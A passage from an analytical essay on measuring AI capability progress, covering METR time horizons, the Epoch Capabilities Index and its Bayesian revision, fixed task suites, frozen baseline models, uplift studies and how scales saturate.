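The ECI and the time horizon both show progress speeding up in 2024, but Lewis thinks they may have the same fault, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of a real speed-up. METR's collection combines very short software actions with much longer jobs, and small differences in reliability matter more on a long job. Suppose a model's success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.5%. On a one-step task, that is a gain of half a percentage point. On a task of 100 steps that must all succeed, the success rate rises from 37% to 61%. Steady progress would then look slow on the short tasks and fast on the long ones.

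Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning arrived in 2024, around the same time as models trained to reason step by step. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have curves about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallower curve, shows no speed-up.

He rightly calls all this far from conclusive. The ECI estimates a separate steepness for each benchmark, so it may have fully corrected for the change. He didn't refit it on only the older or only the newer benchmarks, because with so little data a real speed-up might disappear too. The acceleration may well be real, but the two charts are not independent evidence of it if the tasks behind both changed in the same direction at the same time. Similarly, mercury thermometers made with the same kind of glass would have given matching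 readings at high temperatures, all wrong by the same amount.

### How much the argument rules out

One commenter replied to Lewis that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. But the replies make a stronger case for what people can still do with the metrics than the essay acknowledges.

Some statisticians never accepted Stevens's rules. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) argue that a scale's type depends on the question it is used to answer. They describe a reception where guests got numbered raffle tickets as they arrived, and ticket 126 won. One guest compared the number with her own, using it as a label, then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. They also repeat John Tukey's objection that a scale with slightly uneven steps need not be treated as only ordinal.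 A mercury thermometer that is off by 4 degrees at 350 still gives a great deal of information about sizes. *On Measurement Scales* points out that researchers in psychology, economics and medicine routinely average ordinal ratings. Even Stevens allowed that this often leads to fruitful results.

Lewis accepts that people can compare some gaps without a unit, such as judging that the United States is further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. His objection to the time horizon depends on this ability, since otherwise he would have no reason to find it odd that one update outweighed all earlier progress. He still wants a measure to be nearly identical to capability before anyone trusts its intervals. That standard is too strict for coarse comparisons, such as saying that several years brought more progress than one month, but it is about right for claims that progress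 sped up in a particular quarter, because those claims depend on details that a different curve would change.

An alarm can need even less, because a fixed threshold depends only on the order of scores. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier essay that Lewis cites, lists ranking models and tracking milestones among the things that benchmarks without proper units can still do. In the table above, a threshold of 30 on the original version of the index becomes 4.9 on the logarithmic version and 86.7 on the other, and the index passes it in year 3 on all three. But an alarm that goes off when this year's gain exceeds last year's would do so only on the original version.

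Somebody still has to decide where to put the mark, and the order has to be sound. Vaintrob gives a case where it isn't. One model may solve about 60% of FrontierMath's ordinary problems and 5% of the hardest tier, while another solves 40% and 20%, so neither is plainly better at mathematics. Two versions of Gemini 3 seemed to show this pattern.

Caruso, who runs a company called Q16, answered Lewis by giving up the capability scale. Q16 plans to ask a panel every quarter how likely it is that AI is near a defined threshold, and to publish the answer as a number from 0 to 1. He admits that defining the threshold raises the same difficulty. Once everyone agreed that AI had crossed the threshold, the number would also stay at 1 and couldn't measure any further progress.

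Scales with a natural zero, such as working hours and dollars, easily meet the definition of measurement that Michell (2004) defends in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, which is estimating the ratio between a magnitude and a unit. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a reason to connect hours with ability. In Hilton's theory, a model and a task each draw random numbers, and whichever draws the highest number wins. The model's number of draws is proportional to its strength, and the task's is proportional to its length. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed at a three-hour task 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, of the time. The theory predicts a slope of about 1 for how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and the slopes for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13. So hours may be a decent ratio scale for the odds of finishing a task.

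Even so, a true zero does not determine how much each step matters. Toby Ord, replying to Hilton, prefers Bradley–Terry strengths to Elo because he considers odds the natural quantity. But an Elo rating is a logarithm of strength, so a player who gains 400 points a year makes steady progress in Elo while their Bradley–Terry strength grows tenfold each year. Another of Lewis's commenters made the same point about temperature, noting that cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at 285 K, although the two steps are equal on the Kelvin scale.

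The same commenter said that engineers instead list the outcomes they need and the things they can measure, build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements, and keep checking it. A unit could be useful for such predictions without measuring capability itself. So far, the evidence that units can do this is weak. Lewis notes that time horizons went from about one hour to about five in 2025–26, while METR's studies of AI's effect on programmers' productivity ranged from −20% to (with many caveats) +20%. He thinks economic figures are the least bad summary, because people already know why unemployment or revenue matters. But these figures lag, and they can't be safely extrapolated either. One commenter observed that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

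Lewis also doubts that AI will repeat the success of thermometry, arguing that liquids all expand roughly evenly, while AI measures give curves of quite different shapes. This understates how difficult thermometry was. A water thermometer showed 26 where mercury showed 50, so people did not use water. Regnault's check would work for AI too. One could fit the same index on two separate halves of the benchmarks and see whether the gains between models are the same size. A difference would show that the index's unit depends on the choice of tests, though a match would not prove that the index measures capability.

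### Six tests for a unit

The history of thermometers and the dispute over Lewis's essay suggest six things to ask of any proposed unit.

1. Does it have room to rise? It needs no ceiling in the range that matters, including the models of the next several years.
2. Can people measure its anchors again? An anchor is a model or task whose value on the scale someone has fixed by decision, as with freezing water at 0°C. If a company withdraws the anchor model, nobody can check the scale against it.
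3. Does it stay stable when tasks are added? New tests should make old estimates more precise without changing the relative sizes of past gains.
4. Does it mean anything outside the test? An hour of skilled work does. A point on an index means only what its formula makes it mean.
5. Can developers raise it without raising capability? Training on leaked answers is the obvious way, but choosing which results to publish can do it too.
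6. Does it have a known link to consequences? Someone should have checked that a higher value goes with more useful work, or more danger, and by how much.

Some of these criteria conflict. A public benchmark that never changes is the easiest anchor to measure again, but it is prone to ceilings and gaming, and adding harder tasks risks making the scale less stable. How much each criterion matters also depends on the use. A claim that progress is accelerating depends heavily on stability, because it needs steps that stay the same size. An alarm with a fixed threshold can work with uneven steps, but it needs anchors that people can still measure years later and a link to consequences that justifies the threshold.

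## Fixed task suites and frozen models

The simplest way for an evaluator to get a baseline that lasts is to keep one set of tasks and give it to every new model, or to keep one old model and measure every new one against it. Either would be a fixed baseline, a comparison point that evaluators set at one date and don't change afterward, though keeping it unchanged takes more work than it sounds.

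### Private test sets

A task suite can last for years only if its answers stay out of training data. Evaluators therefore keep some or all of the tasks private, as a held-out set, and publish only the scores.

Using a held-out set tends to expose it. Many leading models run only on their developers' computers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there each time they test a new model. The developer may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has little way of checking.

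A developer can use scores on a private test to inflate a model's result without seeing the questions. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a 50% chance of getting any one of 100 private questions right. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 59 on average. A developer who releases that version gains about 9 points without having improved the model. An evaluator can limit this by scoring only finished models and by keeping a second private set for occasional checks on the first.

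Keeping a test secret doesn't stop AI from saturating it. According to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest of FrontierMath's unpublished problems to resist AI for at least several years. But within two years, even the harder Tier 4 was saturated.

A suite can also change without anyone editing it, because models refuse some tasks. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes 10,552 runs on biology tasks, where refusals were the dominant trend. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, Claude Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of the 100 tasks. If refusals count as failures, its score can't exceed 7%, however good it is at biology. If they don't count, the score covers only seven tasks, which may be easier or harder than the other 93. Two models could be compared on just the tasks both answered, but that would leave at most seven tasks here,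 so one answer would change a model's score by at least 14 percentage points.

### Faulty tasks

Suppose a test's answer key rejects a share r of right answers and accepts a share w of wrong ones. A model that truly succeeds on a share p of the tasks will then get

score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

If the answer key marks 10% of right answers wrong (r) and 5% of wrong answers right (w), a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, and one that answers every question incorrectly scores 5%. A model that scores 97% on a large test of this kind is probably reproducing the key's mistakes.

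Wrongly accepted answers get less attention than wrongly rejected ones, but they can matter more. In SWE-bench Verified, an automatic test decides whether an AI agent's code works. According to a study in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed, so an agent that scored 100% would still have a good deal of room for improvement.

Task labels can also be wrong. METR labels each of its software tasks with an estimate of how long a person would need to complete it. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that, for a task its writer had supplied, METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one.

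Correcting such faults means changing the suite. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, and its estimates of the speed of progress rose considerably, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. An evaluator who has saved every model's result on every task can handle removals by recalculating the old scores without the flawed tasks. Repaired tasks are harder to handle because someone has to run the old models on them again, if those models still exist.

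### Room for later models

FrontierMath Tier 4 gives some idea of how far above today's models a suite has to reach. By the S-curve formula, the best model went from 2.7 below the difficulty of the problems to 3.7 above it in fourteen months, or about 5.5 units a year. A set of equally hard tasks is most informative between scores of 10% and 90%, a range of 4.4 units. At Tier 4's pace it would last about ten months. A suite meant to last five years would need difficulties spread over about 27 units, or six such sets stacked on top of each other. (The pace is rough, since the test changed along the way, and other subjects may move more slowly.)

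The upper sets are the hardest to build. Every model scores close to zero on them for years, so the results can't distinguish a task that is too hard from one that is broken. Long tasks may also be too easy. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch and METR, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) states that agents could already complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks.

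When the best models fail only a few tasks, the estimates depend more on the method of analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that, on METR's own suite, correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% but changed those for earlier models less. The title of METR's November 2026 update says that AI capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

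Open-ended tasks avoid the 100% ceiling. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, one of the five tasks was a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A model can always aim for a faster time, although each further gain may be harder to find.

Real work is another source of difficult tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two leaders on Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. This leaves room to measure improvement in later models, but an employer's standard can drift, so evaluators would need to save examples of graded work and regrade some of them each time they run the tests.

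### When the mix of tasks changes

The work that people give to AI agents also changes from month to month. In November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents finished its researchers' tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these figures:

| Estimated time for a person | Success in March | Success in October |
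|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents, so the rise can't be attributed to improved capability alone. Success rates varied widely by task between August and mid-October. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users.

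The table below shows how much this could matter. It uses the two success rates from the autumn, but the March rates and the shares of each task are invented.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success at monitoring | 70% | 79% |
| Success at writing serving code | 20% | 25% |
| Monitoring as a share of all tasks | 10% | 40% |
| Overall success | 25% | 47% |
| Overall success with March's shares | 25% | 30% |

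Overall success nearly doubles, but better agents account for only 5 of the 22 points. The rest comes from researchers handing over more of the work that agents were already good at.

The real mix of tasks did change, possibly toward both easier and harder work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, describes a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs, which would raise the success rate. It also describes researchers delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, which would lower it. The published rise could therefore overstate or understate the agents' improvement. Some of the rise very likely reflects real improvement, since models also improved over those months on tests whose tasks stayed the same.

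The measurements are also uncertain. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and a task's difficulty was the estimated time a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and found that a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November comparison used an updated method, so its figures can't simply be added to the September charts.

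Publishing success by type of task, and an average with fixed shares as in the last row of the table, would remove much of the ambiguity, but the average would still depend on the shares chosen. PulseAugur's *METR paper differentiates AI productivity uplift across old, new, and value-based tasks* summarises METR's argument that AI speeds up people's old tasks by less than it raises the value of their work, and speeds up their new tasks by more. Suppose a researcher used to spend one hour of a ten-hour day making charts, and AI then makes charts ten times faster. The old day's work now takes 9.1 hours, a speed-up of 1.1. But because charts are now so quick to make, the researcher spends five hours a day on them, and that day's work would have taken 55 hours without AI, a speed-up of 5.5. The gain in value lies between these two figures, because many of the extra charts weren't worth making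 when each one took ten times as long.

### METR's fixed research task

An experiment can keep the mix constant by giving everyone the same task. The most obvious design compares people with AI to people without it, but that is becoming difficult to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR gave up on one such design. METR's first study found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. In the follow-up, many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who expect the most from AI stay away, the study will underestimate AI's benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

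Using an older model as the baseline means that nobody has to work without AI. METR piloted this approach in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), which randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. The runs with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour performance of the runs with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 (8 divided by 4.4).

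Because assignment was random, this is better evidence about the models than OpenAI's delegation figures, but it covers only one task, and METR reviews such notes less than its main research. Another task could give quite a different number. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed the earlier trial that found the 20% slowdown, assuming that its effect would vary between repetitions as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, the results of repeated trials could range from −55% to +193%.

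Later experiments could extend the comparison by measuring the next model against Fable 5, and so on. If five successive models each gave a speed-up of 1.8, the total would be 1.8⁵, or about 19. But if each estimate is typically off by 20%, independently of the others, the errors would multiply too, and the total could easily be 12 or 30.

Multiplying the speed-ups also assumes that they don't depend on the target result. Fable 5's speed-up of 1.8 is for reaching the result that people got with Opus 4.6 in eight hours. In the next comparison, the target would be Fable 5's eight-hour result, which is presumably a faster script and harder to improve. A new model might save little time on the easy improvements and a great deal on the hard ones, so the product of the speed-ups would not describe the time saved on any one piece of work.

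Nor would a 19-fold speed-up on coding make research as a whole 19 times faster. In a July note about Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) uses this formula for the overall speed-up U:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here g is the speed-up on coding, and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else, such as ideas or judgement. If coding took half the time and is now 19 times faster, research speeds up 2.6 times when extra code is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5) and 10 times when it is a good one (σ = 2). METR tests a range of values for σ because nobody knows the right value for AI research.

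An accidental experiment showed even less effect on everyday work. A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and most developers who had been using it for programming went back to Claude Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard found that the rate at which projects accepted their work barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026). Five model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable increase, although starting to use a coding agent at all did. A speed-up on a fixed task is therefore weak evidence for a similar rise in output. These findings are compatible with METR's pilot, because Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 and accepted work also depends on how fast other people review it.

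Comparing every new model directly with Opus 4.6 would avoid the chain and keep the target fixed. But people using new models would eventually reach that target in minutes, and might spend most of that time reading the instructions. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes using estimates of how long unaided people would take as the fixed baseline. An evaluator would estimate once how long each of about 50 tasks would have taken a person in 2022 (80 hours, say, for a basic JavaScript interpreter), then time people doing the tasks with each new AI system. If the tasks took an hour each on average, a round would cost roughly $10,000. The baseline would always remain available, but any mistake in the original estimates would affect every later round.

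### Keeping an old model

A company that retires a model usually leaves its published scores in place, but outsiders can no longer run it on new or repaired tasks or use it in experiments like METR's. Access can also end suddenly and for reasons outside the developer's control, as it did when Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks. The Epoch Capabilities Index is anchored to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which only their developers can keep available. An evaluator who has warning can still link the old model to its replacement by running both on the same tasks.

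Open-weight models are more durable, because anyone can keep a copy and the developer can't take it back. The evaluator should also save the software that runs the model and its settings, since changing these can change the answers. A baseline need not be at the frontier, so it matters little that the best open models are weaker than the best closed ones. It does need to score well away from 0% and 100%. At Tier 4's pace of 5.5 units a year, a model that scored 90% on one year's tasks would score around 4% on the next year's harder tasks, so evaluators would need to add a newer comparison model about once a year.

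An old model with no web access during the test also helps to detect leaked answers, since it can't have seen the answers to tasks written after its release. Suppose a new model beats it by 30 points on an old public benchmark, but by only 10 points on fresh tasks of the same kind and difficulty. Some of the extra 20 points may then come from leaks.

A model with frozen weights can still improve its score, because the score also depends on its prompt, the tools it can use and how much text it may process. For example, a 2024 model might solve 30% of a suite with 2024 tools and 45% with 2026 tools. If a 2026 model solves 60% with the 2026 tools, it leads the older model's original score by 30 points, but leads by only 15 when both use the 2026 tools.

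The 15-point lead measures what the new weights contributed, but someone tracking total change needs the 30-point figure, because people use models and tools together. An evaluator who gives the old model better tools every year and reports only its gap to the newest model has a sliding baseline, even though the old model's weights never change. The evaluator should keep the original score and set-up and report both comparisons.

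### The cost of a fixed score

Evaluators can still measure progress with a saturated suite by fixing a score, say 80%, and tracking the lowest cost per task at which any available model reaches it. That cost can keep halving long after the best score has stopped rising.

In a July note on measures of agent ability, METR (2026) points out that this indicator gives a finite number only if the model can reach the score at all. If each generation cut the cost of every score by the same factor, that factor would be all anyone needed to know. METR sees some reason to doubt this, because new models seem to matter most at high spending, where they reach scores that were almost impossible for older models at any price. With invented figures, the pattern looks like this:

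| Fixed score | Old model | New model | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2 | $1 | 2 times |
| 70% | $20 | $4 | 5 times |
| 90% | out of reach | $30 | undefined |

Someone who followed only the first row would see a modest saving and miss the new ability shown in the last row. An evaluator should therefore fix several scores, including some that no model has reached yet.

Recent figures suggest that the cost of a given level of performance is still falling. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 achieves similar performance with 26% fewer compute steps on average, which would cut the cost by 26% if the price per step stayed constant. Zhu's quality-adjusted price index also fell, but its rate of decline was sensitive to contamination, and old public tests are where a cheap model is most likely to have seen the answers. Prices can also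 fall without any change in the technology if a provider accepts a smaller profit.

The cost of the best performance, by contrast, has risen. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026, at an average of $26.54 and 45 minutes per task (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). In June, the most expensive model cost $1.78 per task, though on an earlier and easier version of the index.

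Higher spending can look like better technology. Ord gives the example of agents that can complete tasks three times as long each year. If the cost of running them also triples each year, they stay equally expensive relative to people. If it grows faster, they become less competitive even as their measured abilities improve, and part of that improvement comes from heavy use of computing power. A fixed suite therefore needs a fixed budget per task, with results at higher budgets reported in a separate series. A change in cost can matter as much as a change in the top score. If the cost of the $26.54 task fell to 27 cents, the best score would not change, but the same money would pay for about a hundred times as many tasks.

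## Joining many benchmarks into one scale

At FrontierMath Tier 4's pace, a suite would need about six sets of problems of increasing difficulty to last five years. Benchmarks that different groups published in different years already form something like this series, but someone has to work out how their difficulties compare. In data from Epoch AI, for example, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock exam for the AIME (an American school mathematics competition) and 19% on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath is much harder, at least for that model. If enough models have been tested on more than one benchmark, one can order all the benchmarks by difficulty and place every model on the same scale, including models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

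Examiners use a statistical method called item response theory (IRT) to place students who sat different exams on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) adapts IRT to AI, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the paper's approach to data that Epoch keeps updating.

### From overlapping scores to a scale

Each model m gets a latent capability C, a position on the scale that nobody observes directly but that one can infer from its scores. Each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

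score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

This is the earlier S-curve with a slope added. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (slope 0.08) and ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI.

Now take an old model and a new one that share no test, and a middle model that took both tests.

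| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | – |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | – | 73% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0 and both slopes are assumed to be 1, the old model's score of 50% means its capability is also 0. The middle model's 88% on the easy test puts its capability at 2. Its 12% on the hard test puts it 2 below that test's difficulty, which is therefore 4. The new model is 1 above the hard test, at 5, so it leads the old model by 5 units. Running the missing tests would check this result, since the formula predicts about 2% for the old model on the hard test and 99% for the new one on the easy test.

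The result depends heavily on the assumed slopes. If the hard test has a slope of 2 instead of 1, its difficulty comes out at 3 and the new model at 3.5, and all four scores still fit perfectly. A second bridging model would show which slope is right. If it scores 73% on the easy test, it should score 4.7% on the hard test with a slope of 1, and 1.8% with a slope of 2. The new model's estimated lead, 5 units or 3.5, therefore depends on a difference of about three percentage points on a test that the second bridging model nearly always fails.

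Ho and colleagues had far more data, with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These cover about a fifth of the possible combinations and provide roughly five scores for every number they had to estimate. No set of values reproduces all the scores exactly, so their software searches for the set with the smallest total squared error plus a small penalty on extreme values. They gave it no information about release dates or computing power, but the fitted capabilities of frontier models still rose steadily over time, so the trend comes from the scores and not from an assumption.

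Before putting scores into the formula, Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as 0% and the best possible score, allowing for known faulty questions, counts as 100% (*Included benchmarks*). On a four-option exam, 62.5% becomes 50%. Epoch puts the error rate of the old FrontierMath Tier 4 at 40%, so a score of 38% on it becomes 63%, which moves a model from below the test's difficulty to above it.

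### Choosing a zero and a unit

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the scores the formula predicts, because only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling every slope doesn't change them either. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero or its unit, so whoever builds the scale has to choose both.

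Ho and colleagues chose a benchmark, WinoGrande (a 2019 test of common-sense reading), and gave it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI uses two models as its anchors:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

The third column below applies this to the paper's estimates, using Sonnet's June 2024 version and GPT-5 at high effort. The last column gives the values from Epoch AI's own series.

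| Model | Ho and colleagues' scale | Converted to ECI | Epoch's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 125 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, converting between the scales preserves only the ratios of gaps between scores. GPT-5's score is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the first scale and 1.2 times on the second, but on both, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.25 times the gap between Sonnet and GPT-5. WinoGrande, which is zero on the first scale, is at about 87 on the second. The two sets of estimates also agree to within 2 points, which is mildly reassuring, though these models fall between the anchors, where the estimates have the least room to differ.

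Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula makes this true by construction, since equal rises in score multiply the odds of success on any given test by the same factor. Epoch also compared the scale with an outside measure, noting that 5 points at launch roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. That comparison is now a little circular because METR's time horizons have become one of the index's inputs.

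### What moves when tests are added

The ECI started with nearly 40 benchmarks and now has 59, with scores for 264 models. Each update fits everything again, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. The anchors can't change, which has an odd side effect. Suppose new results raise the estimate for GPT-5 and leave all the others alone:

| Model | Raw value before | ECI before | Raw value after | ECI after |
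|---|---|---|---|---|
| An older model | 1.4 | 120 | 1.4 | 121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.8 | 130 | 1.8 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 150 | 2.7 | 150 |
| The newest model | 3.2 | 165 | 3.2 | 161 |

Only GPT-5's estimate improved, yet its published score did not change, while the newest model lost 4 points. An alarm set at 163 would have gone off and then seemed mistaken after the update.

The effect grows with distance from the anchors. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is 44 points above Sonnet, more than twice the gap between the two anchors, Sonnet and GPT-5. If that gap is really 5% wider than Epoch estimates, Fable 5.2's score drops by about 2 points.

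When a commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* asked how Epoch planned to rebase the index over time, the reply was that the rough plan was to try to keep the two anchors as benchmarks were added and dropped. This should be easier than keeping a frozen model running, because stored scores can keep an anchor fixed. An anchor model such as Sonnet doesn't have to be run on new benchmarks if other models' scores link them to the ones it was already tested on.

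### The Bayesian revision

In November 2026 Epoch changed how it fits the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

The old approach looked for one best value per model. To draw error bars, Ho and colleagues checked how far they could push a model's capability before the total error rose by 5%, a cut-off that doesn't correspond to any particular probability. The new approach generates thousands of sets of values that are all plausible given the scores. A model's ECI is its average across these sets, and Epoch publishes a range that contains 90% of them. (The anchors have no range. Epoch puts them at 130 and 150 in every set, so each other model's range describes its position relative to those two.)

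Keeping the whole sets also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two models are 2 points apart and each estimate has a standard error of 1.5. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1, and the lead could easily be due to chance. But the models probably took many of the same tests, so overestimating those tests' difficulty raises both estimates. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2 × 0.2), or 0.95, and the lead looks fairly solid. With the Bayesian version, one can count how often each model comes out ahead.

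Epoch's new model also expects less noise near the ends of a test. If μ is the expected score and σ is the noise at the midpoint, the standard deviation is

2σ × √(μ × (1 − μ))

With σ at 10 percentage points, this gives 10 points at a score of 50%, 6 at 90% and 2 at 99%. The decrease makes sense because a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary. But it also gives near-perfect scores more influence than they had under least squares, and luck and faulty questions distort those scores most.

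The formula would give a model with a perfect score infinite capability, so Epoch limits every score to between 0.1% and 99.9%. With ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% puts a model 33 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty. An upper limit of 99% would make that 22 points, and 99.99% would make it 44. A model's scores on other benchmarks pull its estimate back toward the level they imply, but Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of limit still matters.

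It is therefore risky to compare scores from before and after the revision. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, but the 8-point gain is meaningful only if both scores come from the same fit.

### Anthropic's and METR's versions

Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a page in data scientist Hugo Bowne-Anderson's online notes, Anthropic copied Epoch's code and added private tests. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

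Private tests are harder to train on by accident, and a company can write difficult ones as soon as it needs them. But while hundreds of internal tests connect Anthropic's models with each other, comparatively few public tests connect them with other companies' models. Anthropic's scores could therefore all be too high or too low without making the fit much worse, so an AECI score can't be used in place of an ECI score.

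The AECI is better suited to following one company's progress, and METR used it that way. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the resulting estimate. Outsiders can refit Epoch's index on other tests, because its code and data are public, but they can't refit the AECI. They also can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

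METR also has an index, the MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix to their November update, which covers public models and capabilities relevant to speeding up AI research. An index for that purpose can reasonably rank models differently from a general one, as Epoch's subject indexes already do. In September, Lee put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but behind it on software engineering (164 to 167).

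### Whether the scale can saturate

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists "saturation-proof" among the index's features. The index can still measure progress after one benchmark saturates, as long as others have room for higher scores, but this becomes difficult once the hardest benchmarks saturate too.

Suppose the hardest test has a difficulty of 170, a slope of 0.1 and noise of 5 percentage points at the midpoint. The last column shows roughly how precisely that test alone can place a model under Epoch's new assumptions.

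| True ECI | Expected score | Noise in the score | Error in the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 50% | 5 points | 2 points |
| 190 | 88% | 3.2 points | 3 points |
| 210 | 98.2% | 1.3 points | 8 points |
| 230 | 99.75% | 0.5 points | 20 points |

The scale has no upper limit, but its estimates become less certain the further a model's ability exceeds the hardest benchmark. This is still a better way to fail than MMLU's, because readers of an ECI chart would see the uncertainty ranges widen, whereas MMLU scores appeared as a flat line.

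Epoch includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after rescaling. A model that scored above 90% on all but three of its tests would therefore have no ECI, however many tests it had taken. To keep rating stronger models, the index needs new, harder benchmarks that existing models can already partly solve, because a test on which every model scores zero can't be linked to the other benchmarks.

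Scores at the top of the scale are uncertain even with a steady supply of hard tests. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet and most scores sat on the flat bottom of the curve. A model that does well on such a test may get too high a score until more results arrive. Record scores, which attract the most attention, are therefore among the most likely to change.

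At the bottom of the scale, the problem is missing scores. Epoch leaves out models from before 2023 because it has too few scores for them, so the ECI can't measure the distance from GPT-3 to today's models. A group that rebuilt the index also found that nobody had run current frontier models on some of the old question-answering tests. There is little reason to pay for those runs, since the models would get nearly everything right. The index therefore links 2026 models to 2023 models through models in between, like the middle model in the small example.

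### One number for several skills

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab wanted to put people on the same scale as AI models. This was difficult because most people score near 100% on ARC-AGI's puzzles and near chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single ranking of people and models can therefore be right for both tests.

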